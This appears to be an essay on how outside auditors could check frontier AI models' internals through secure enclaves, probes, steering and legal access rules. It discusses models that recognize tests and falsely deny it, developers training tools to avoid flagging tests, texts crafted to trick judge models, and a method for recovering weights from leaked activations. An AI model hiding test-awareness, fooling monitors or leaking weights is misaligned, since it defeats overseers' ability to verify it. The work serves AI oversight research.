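An evaluator could do all of this without having the weights file. The harder design problem is deciding what the evaluator may take out of the enclave. If the raw activations stay inside, the evaluator's analysis has to run there too.

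The ICML paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. Any such deployment requires deciding who hosts the machine. If the developer hosts it, the weights stay in the developer's own building, but the developer can more easily forge an attestation. If an independent party hosts it, the developer has to send its encrypted weights to hardware that somebody else can tamper with.

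According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, while the interface is a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. The claim about enclaves is too optimistic for the largest models. Trask and colleagues list as future work both enclaves that span many machines and software that hides a model's architecture from evaluators.

### Pour Demain's demonstration

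Pour Demain has tested part of this on a large model. Tinfoil, the company whose secure containers hosted the test, describes it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips and read its activations with vLLM-Lens, a free library from the UK AI Security Institute. It also demonstrated its controls on access and on what leaves the enclave.

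GLM-5.1 was far larger than the models in the earlier enclave pilots, but its weights were public, so the test did not show that the controls would stop a determined thief. McCann-Sayles and Verma report the system's speed but no findings about the model itself.

Reading activations made the enclave's overhead much larger. A graphics chip needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor for each token. To save time, the server normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. But vLLM-Lens copies out activations with small pieces of code that run after each layer, and a replay skips that code. The server therefore has to send every instruction separately, and in an enclave they all cross an encrypted link.

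| Setup | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no activations read | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off, no activations read | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording off, vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These times appear to come from a second model. For GLM-5.1, McCann-Sayles and Verma give slowdowns of 6.7% in the first setup and 33.4% in the third. These percentages leave out the much larger slowdown from turning off the recording. The time rises almost fivefold, from 0.445 seconds in the fastest setup in the table to 2.168 seconds in the one an auditor needs.

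That slowdown may shrink when a server handles many requests at once. *vLLM-Lens*, the library's announcement, reports that outside an enclave, generating 1,000 replies took only about 20% longer when reading one layer. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest turning off the recording only for the layers that an auditor reads, but nobody has built this yet.

The library can handle very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. They cite Read and colleagues, who found evaluation awareness in that model but not in smaller ones, so a probe that works only on small models could miss important behavior.

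However, the library was not designed for confidentiality. It returns the activations to whoever sent the request, so in an enclave the exit controls must sit between the library and the auditor. It also works only with the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. Gradients and expert routing would require additional code.

| Part of the arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
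| Encrypted memory and attestation on one machine | In commercial use |
| Reading a large model's activations in an enclave | Demonstrated on an open-weight model |
| Steering | Supported by vLLM-Lens |
| Gradients and expert routing | Proposed |
| Controls on what leaves the enclave | Demonstrated on an open-weight model |
| Enclaves spanning many machines, hidden architecture | Planned |
| The whole arrangement on a closed model | No published trial |

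### What could leak

Activations are not weights, but a thief can use them to work out some of the weights. The last step of a language model is the easiest target, because it is a single multiplication. If *h* is the final activation, *s* the list of scores for every possible next token, and *U* the table of weights that connects them, then

*s* = *Uh*.

Suppose *h* contains 8,192 numbers. Someone who collects *h* and *s* for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens can put the activations side by side in a table *H* and the scores in a table *S*. Then *S* = *UH*, so

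*U* = *SH*⁻¹.

Rounding makes the result approximate, but extra examples reduce the error. With 100,000 possible tokens, *U* contains about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The earlier layers are harder to recover because they combine several operations and mix information between tokens. But a thief could also train an imitation on the activations, which provide thousands of numbers per token instead of the one word that ordinary access provides.

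The amount of data that leaves the enclave limits both attacks. An activation of 8,192 two-byte numbers is about 16 kilobytes.

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Activations at one layer for a million tokens | 16 gigabytes |
| NLA descriptions of 50 tokens in each of 10,000 transcripts, at 1,000 bytes each | 500 megabytes |
| A two-byte probe score for each of a million tokens | 2 megabytes |
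| A yes-or-no verdict on each of 10,000 transcripts | 1.25 kilobytes |
| One yes-or-no verdict on the whole run | 1 bit |

If an auditor secretly programmed the 10,000 verdicts to encode weights instead of results, the verdicts could carry 1,250 weights at one byte each. Stealing a trillion weights this way would take 800 million audits.

A limit on volume doesn't protect short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into the same verdicts 39 times, so the developer should keep keys and customer data out of the enclave. The model's architecture is also easy to leak. A linear probe needs one learned number for each number in the activation, so an auditor who brings a finished probe has to know how many there are, which is the model's width. The auditor could instead send training examples and code that adapts to any width, and the enclave could train the probe without revealing the width.

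The limit also has to cover everything the auditor can observe. Even if an enclave releases only a single bit, the time it takes can carry information about the model. A limit on each run also doesn't cap the total information released if the auditor can order as many runs as they like.

### Reading and changing a model's internals

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of different kinds of access in a matrix that separates reading a model's internals from changing them. The table gives some of their ratings.

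| Access | Theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access continuing after the agreed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

"High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean an attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and considered access for companies and independent researchers, not for government regulators.

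They conclude that write access (permission to change the internals) carries the highest risk. They count modifying activations as write access, so steering falls into the same category as changing the weights or removing a safeguard. Their examples of the risk include planting a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for harmful behavior, and corrupting the model with bad training data.

Those attacks change the model permanently, while steering changes it only during the run. If the steering is done in an enclave that deletes its copy of the model afterwards, the steered model never reaches the public. Someone could still use steering to suppress the model's refusals and get it to write dangerous instructions. To guard against this, the developer can withhold the text of steered runs and release only a count of how often the behavior under study occurred.

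The classification matters because steering is the best way to test whether recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. A regulator that copied the matrix without separating steering from changes to the weights could make steering experiments the hardest to get permission for.

### What auditors lose under a tight limit

*Auditor in a box* proposes letting an enclave release only one bit per run. Before anything runs, both parties sign a plan that sets out the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. The one-bit limit makes the worst-case leak easy to calculate, but because the plan is fixed, the auditor has to know in advance what to ask.

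If an auditor's probe flags 9,450 of 10,000 transcripts, the model may have recognized nearly every test, or the probe may be reacting to the format of the prompts, as Devbunova's did. An auditor with the activations could look at the tokens that triggered the probe and retrain it the same afternoon. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no verdicts has to guess the cause, write a new plan and get the developer to sign it. If each plan takes two days to agree, a 20-day evaluation allows ten attempts.

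The auditor can avoid some of this by debugging the software on an open-weight model beforehand and by including ordinary requests in the same format as the tests. If the probe flags those too, the auditor can detect the fault from the verdicts alone. The limit causes the most trouble when a result is unexpected and the plan contains no suitable comparison.

An auditor could get around this by exploring freely inside the enclave. *INTCC* (2026) describes a system in which users can issue new commands after an enclave has started. The sensitive data stays in a protected part of the system, which tracks everything computed from that data and releases results only through functions approved in advance. An auditor could retrain a probe 200 times and see a two-byte accuracy figure after each attempt, 400 bytes in total, but still couldn't read the passages that led to a puzzling score.

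A language model inside the enclave could read them instead. *Auditor in a box* proposes an open-weight model for this, since both sides can inspect it. But either side can practice on its own copy until it finds a text that tricks the model into giving the answer that side wants. The proposed defense is for the enclave to choose at random among several models, so that a text has to trick all of them to work reliably. The published prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but nobody has tested it against an opponent who is trying to cheat.

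The same proposal includes an appeals process, intended to let a wrongly flagged developer produce evidence that clears it. The developer can change the data slightly to show that the flag disappears, or ask a second question whose answer explains the flag. Either step happens inside the enclave, under rules both sides have signed.

That works for a misread product name, but not for a suspicion of being tested. If the developer rewrites an oddly formatted document and the flag disappears, the probe may have been reacting to the format itself, or the format may have made the model suspicious and the rewrite removed that suspicion. Appeals also correct only false alarms, because a developer has no reason to appeal when the check misses something.

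### Secure rooms, embedded evaluators and remote interfaces

Evaluators can explore more freely in a secure room than under a signed plan, if the developer is willing to let them in. They work on the developer's premises, on machines with no outside connection, and someone checks their notes before they leave. They can look at individual tokens and follow up on surprises. But they have to trust that the machine is running the right model, and they will remember what they learned about its design.

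An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before the work starts, so that the developer can't restrict them when a review becomes uncomfortable. It also recommends a procedure for requesting more access, since nobody can list every need in advance. It warns that overly strict terms could keep evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. Tight limits on what can leave an enclave create the same problem.

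Besides worrying about future access, embedded evaluators may soften their findings because they get to know the staff. Rotating evaluators reduces this risk, though each new one has to learn the company's systems.

A remote interface takes less effort to arrange. The model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators request activations or steering over a connection that the developer logs. For such deliberate access, Hurel and colleagues recommend interfaces limited to the agreed task, reviews of query patterns, and credentials that expire automatically. The logs protect the developer but also let it see every test the evaluator runs. Without attestation, the evaluator also has to trust that the activations are genuine.

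| Arrangement | Freedom to explore | Can the developer see the tests? | Evidence that the right model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a narrow exit | Low | No, if the enclave holds | Attestation and a fingerprint of the weights |
| Remote interface with logging | Medium to high | Yes | The developer's word |
| Secure room | High | Usually | The developer's word, plus what the visitor can inspect |
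| Embedded evaluator | Highest | Usually | Direct inspection of internal systems |

*Auditor in a box* suggests combining human evaluators with enclaves. It notes that METR has already placed an evaluator inside Anthropic to look for problems. Such an evaluator could find out which questions are worth asking and turn one into an automatic check that runs in an enclave and releases, for example, one bit a week. The evaluator would return from time to time to confirm that the check is still connected to the systems in use and that nothing is bypassing it, because an enclave can't establish this alone.

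For activation-based checks, the embedded evaluator could read flagged transcripts to find out what sets off the probe, then finalize the probe and its threshold. The enclave would run this check on each new version of the model. The evaluator would have to validate the probe again each time, because further training can change how a model represents a test.

### Who builds the measuring tool?

Running the developer's tool in an enclave, even a perfectly secure one, doesn't fix flaws in the tool. If the tool's training data contained no office work, or its threshold is too high, the outsider's results will have the same faults.

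For linear probes, outsiders can avoid this. A probe for activations of 8,192 numbers has only 8,193 learned values, including the constant, and one study needed 16 pairs of prompts to train one. The auditor can send the enclave examples that the developer has never seen, and the enclave can record the activations and fit the probe. The developer never learns which direction the probe reads, so it can't easily train a later model to evade the probe. The main remaining problem is choosing good examples.

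An NLA is much harder to build independently. The outsider would have to train two copies of the model under study, which requires changing their weights. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the original and the two copies would take up three terabytes before training began. Pour Demain's eight chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Most outsiders would therefore have to use the developer's NLA.

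The NLA could have picked up blind spots from the model that wrote its first training descriptions, and a good reconstruction score wouldn't reveal them. A dishonest developer could also train the verbalizer to avoid mentioning tests.

An auditor with steering access can check for this by building their own "this is a test" vector, adding it to the model's activations during ordinary work, and counting how often the NLA's descriptions mention a test. They would also add vectors for unrelated concepts, such as bread or trains, for comparison. If the descriptions often mention those concepts but rarely mention a test, the auditor has reason to doubt that a description with no mention of a test shows the model suspects nothing. Frequent mentions of a test would be less conclusive, since the model's natural suspicions may look different from planted ones.

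Before running any of these tests, the auditor should have the developer commit to a fingerprint of both the model and the NLA. Otherwise the developer could replace the NLA between the validation and the audit.

### The office scenario in an enclave

An outsider could check the model's denial as follows.

1. The developer loads the weights, and the enclave records their fingerprint. The auditor sends in the simulated office, the question to ask afterwards, and the examples for training a probe.
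2. The enclave trains the probe and sets its threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of ordinary office transcripts.
3. The model works through 1,000 versions of the scenario. The probe reads the activations from the work itself, before anyone mentions a test. Then the enclave asks the model whether it thought it was being tested.
4. The enclave runs the same 1,000 scenarios with a "this is a test" vector subtracted, and again with a random vector of the same size subtracted.
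5. For each of the 3,000 runs, the enclave releases three bits: whether the model broke the rule, whether it denied noticing a test, and whether the probe raised a flag. That comes to 1,125 bytes.

Suppose the model denies noticing a test in all 1,000 unsteered runs, and the probe flags 300 of them. If *q* is the share of runs flagged, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the catch rate, the share of runs in which the model was in the state that the probe detects is

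π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *q* at 30% and *f* at 1%, π is about 29% if the probe catches every case, 31% if it catches 95%, and 59% if it catches half. So even without knowing the catch rate, the auditor could report that, sampling error aside, at least 29% of the denials were probably false. This assumes that the 1% false-alarm rate also holds for the staged scenarios, and that the probe really detects recognition of a test.

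Suppose the model broke the rule in 20 of the unsteered runs, 22 of the runs with the random vector, and 60 of the runs with the test vector subtracted. The increase from 20 to 60 is too large to be chance, and general disruption is unlikely to have caused it, because the random vector barely changed the count. So recognizing tests probably kept the model from breaking the rule in some runs.

After all this, the outsider would know:

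- which software ran, and the fingerprint of the weights it used
- how often the model denied noticing a test while the probe indicated that it had noticed
- whether suppressing the concept of a test changed how often the model broke the rule
- how the probe performed on the auditor's own comparison cases

The outsider still wouldn't know whether any particular denial was false. About ten of the 1,000 runs could be flagged even if the model had noticed nothing, and the exit limit hides the passages that would help identify those runs. The outsider also wouldn't know whether the public uses the same model.

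## What do the rules require, and which claims can each kind of evidence support?

An outsider can run a test like this only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to allow it. The European Union has the strongest compulsory powers. American federal arrangements are voluntary, and the two best-known state laws mainly govern what developers must publish and report.

### What European law requires

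Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not give outside evaluators a right of access.

The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces these rules, can demand access to models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global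 turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also ask "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't mention activations, but that phrase describes reading activations and steering quite closely. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations anyway. The Commission could therefore check the denial in the office scenario without any of the three substitutes for open access.

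Two other provisions concern problems outside evaluators already face. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, which helps keep test questions secret. It would still have to take the developer's word that the logging was off, unless it asked for an attestation. Developers must also avoid technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". An enclave that releases only one bit per run might break this rule if the evaluators needed to see individual tokens.

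Finding independent experts may be difficult because the most experienced evaluators are also the most likely to have ties to AI developers. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier laboratories on pre-release evaluations, and METR has reviewed models under agreements with several of them. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude anyone with such ties.

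No model has to pass a Commission evaluation before release. The AI Office began with formal requests for information, which it first sent on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office will need many more technical staff to run white-box evaluations itself. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

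### Does the EU code promise activations to outsiders?

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The provisions on access are in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Future of Life Institute has posted a copy online.

Appendix 3.4 grants "model evaluation teams" adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients and the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Apollo Research describes the provision as covering in-house evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reads Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 together as extending it to independent outside evaluators.

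The text supports the Future of Life Institute's reading. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Appendix 3.4 also includes a rule about external evaluators' staffing, which would be out of place if the appendix covered only employees.

The promise is weak, though, because a developer could argue that activations were not "appropriate" for a particular evaluation, and it may take security risks into account when deciding. The developer can also do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

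The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match Level 1 of their own access levels to best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art, and Level 3, the only one with full access to activations, to the more innovative standard. The code expects signatories to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases. If Charnock and colleagues are right, a developer could usually meet that expectation without letting outsiders see any activations.

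Other parts of the code are more definite. Signatories may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without that evaluator's express permission. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. It also defines independent evaluators as those who reach their conclusions free from the developer's control. METR might not meet that definition under its agreement with Anthropic, which let the company edit METR's summary.

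### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much third parties were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested the model.

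New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, takes the same approach. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. Neither law entitles outside evaluators to activations, or even to chat access before release.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

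1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

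The companies set dates in December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

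The auditors could start a month before the standards exist, and the standards are internal to each company. None of the four layers specifies what the auditor may see. If a company uses activation-based checks for monitoring, its auditor could reasonably ask to examine them, but the company could refuse without breaking the Accord.

A separate June 2026 executive order set up a federal review of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) objected that the review framework was confidential, so the public can't tell whether federal reviewers receive activations.

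| Rule | Binding? | Who gets access | Does it cover activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No outsider | No |
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | Yes, once the Commission demands access | The Commission and its experts | In effect, if the Commission asks |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | "As appropriate" |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | No outsider | No |
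| US executive order of June 2026 | No | The federal government | Not public |
| White House Accord | No | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified |

### What the rules say about self-reports

None of these rules sets conditions for using a model's statements about itself as evidence. The EU code comes closest. It lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires evaluations to minimize the risk that the model deceives the evaluators. A developer that relied on a model's denial without checking it would have trouble showing that it had minimized this risk.

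SB 53 requires developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so a false denial in the office scenario would probably not count.

The rules are much stricter about what companies say. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the AI Act allows fines for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information. If a company tells a regulator that its model didn't recognize a test, the company is responsible for that claim, even if the model is the company's only source. The regulator can then ask the company for its evidence.

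### Proposals for deeper access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI proposed that if a developer's own staff used activations or steering to evaluate a model, outside evaluators should get equivalent access. The developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. For example, Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, so under this proposal its outside evaluators would have been able to repeat the experiment.

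This would put the burden of justification on the developer, which is its main advantage over "as appropriate". But equal access alone would favor developers that do less, because a company that never reads its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them. Apollo and AVERI therefore also propose that every developer provide access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. They suggest that the EU could adopt such a standard through guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access. Apollo evaluates frontier models and would benefit from deeper access, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest.

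Developers still object mainly on the grounds of theft, trade secrets and staff time. Lobbyists responding to a draft of the EU code also called for it to recognize other kinds of outside assessment after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. These are useful for finding failures, but the model is already in use by then, and researchers who have only the public product can't read its activations.

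RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. An evaluator without enforcement powers might get more cooperation, though it could do less with what it found. RUSI also says developers have a reason to want a common standard, since without one each company negotiates alone with governments that can pressure it. In June 2026, for instance, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended the models for all customers.

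*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels require technology that isn't ready yet.

These levels differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, because an auditor could have full access to activations and still deserve little confidence, for example if the developer chose all the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally. They warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and the Accord's first deadline carries that risk because a company can meet it by signing a contract.

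In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed going beyond the Accord with legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Under current arrangements, embedded evaluators can lose access after an unwelcome report, and a legal right to be there could protect them.

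Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Hosting evaluators would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. A law could limit this burden by covering only frontier developers. The EU code's lead drafters, for example, assumed its safety rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Sacks's objection is about competition and doesn't bear on the quality of the evidence that embedded evaluators could collect.

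### Four claims and three kinds of evidence

A developer that cites a self-report to a regulator may be making several claims at once. The table lists four of them separately. It is based on the assumptions that outside auditors of a laboratory-run check choose the transcripts and can order reruns, and that an enclave can run a probe on a closed model's activations. No published trial has yet run such a probe in an enclave.

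| Claim | Kind of evidence | What it supports | Whom the regulator must trust | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the deployed one | Behavioral test | The two gave similar answers to the prompts tried | The developer, not to treat evaluators' requests differently | Differences too large to be chance |
| | Laboratory-run check | The developer committed to a particular weights file | The developer, to have used that file in the test and in the product | A rerun or public reply that doesn't match the file |
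| | Secure enclave | Particular weights ran in the test, and in the product only if there is a separate check on it | The chip maker, the host and whoever checks the public replies | A different fingerprint, or a stolen signing key |
| The stated test was run as described | Behavioral test | The evaluator sent these prompts and got these replies | The evaluator, and the developer if it hosts the test | Missing records, or a failed repeat |
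| | Laboratory-run check | The results fit a protocol fixed in advance | The developer, for the original records | Missing transcripts, or reruns that disagree |
| | Secure enclave | The agreed code ran on the agreed material | The chip maker, the host and the people who reviewed the code | A forged attestation, or a flaw in the code |
| The self-report agrees with what a tool reads inside | Behavioral test | Nothing, because no tool reads the activations | Nobody, as there is no result to rely on | Nothing, for the same reason |
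| | Laboratory-run check | How often the two agree in the sample | The developer, for the activations and the tool | A second team that gets other results, or undisclosed exclusions |
| | Secure enclave | How often the two agree, using the outsider's own probe | The chip maker and host, and the auditor who trained the probe | An error in the code, or a rerun that disagrees |
| The model hides nothing relevant | Behavioral test | No concealment showed in the situations tried | The evaluator, to have tried realistic and varied situations | One confirmed case of concealment |
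| | Laboratory-run check | Concealment that the tool can detect is rare in the sampled pool | The developer, for the tool and a complete list of transcripts | A confirmed case, or many missed planted cases |
| | Secure enclave | The same, without relying on the developer's tool | The chip maker and host, and the auditor's choice of scenarios | A confirmed case, or many missed planted cases |

The third claim alone doesn't establish whether the report is true. For that, a regulator also needs the tool's error rates. Whichever kind of evidence it uses, the regulator should ask for a record of every run, so that the developer can't report only the best results.

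### Combining the three

For the first claim, the best combination is a test in an enclave followed by spot checks, in which the auditor has random public replies recomputed on the tested weights. If the developer secretly sent 5% of its traffic to a different model, a random sample of 59 replies would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. This works only if the developer can't predict which replies the auditor will pick, and if the auditor can tell differences caused by a substitute model from ordinary rounding differences.

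For the third claim, a regulator could combine the developer's NLA with an outsider's probe. Suppose 300 of 1,000 denials are false. The NLA catches 50% of the false ones and the probe catches 60%, and each wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. The regulator investigates any denial that either tool flags. If the tools' errors are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 80%

of the false denials, or 240, and they wrongly flag about 14 of the 700 true ones. If the NLA catches only cases that the probe also catches, the pair finds just 180. The auditor can find out which is closer to the truth by running both tools on the same planted models.

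An outsider's probe is especially useful when it disagrees with the developer's NLA. If the NLA finds nothing and the probe flags 300 denials, the regulator can ask the developer a specific question, and an evaluator inside the company can then read the flagged passages. The Commission could already demand the access this requires, while American regulators would mostly depend on the developer's consent.

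Behavioral tests add little direct support for the third claim, but running them first can refute some self-reports. The regulator can then save the more expensive checks for the rest.

No combination can establish the fourth claim, because it covers every situation and everything the model might hide. A regulator could ask the developer for a narrower claim instead. For example, the developer might report that a check found no discrepancies in 3,000 randomly chosen office scenarios and caught all 59 planted cases mixed in with them. The first result implies that detectable discrepancies occur in at most about 0.1% of the pool, and the second implies a catch rate of at least 95%, if the planted cases resemble natural ones. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so together they imply, with at least 90% confidence, that this version of the model gave a false report in at most about 0.1% of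 such scenarios.
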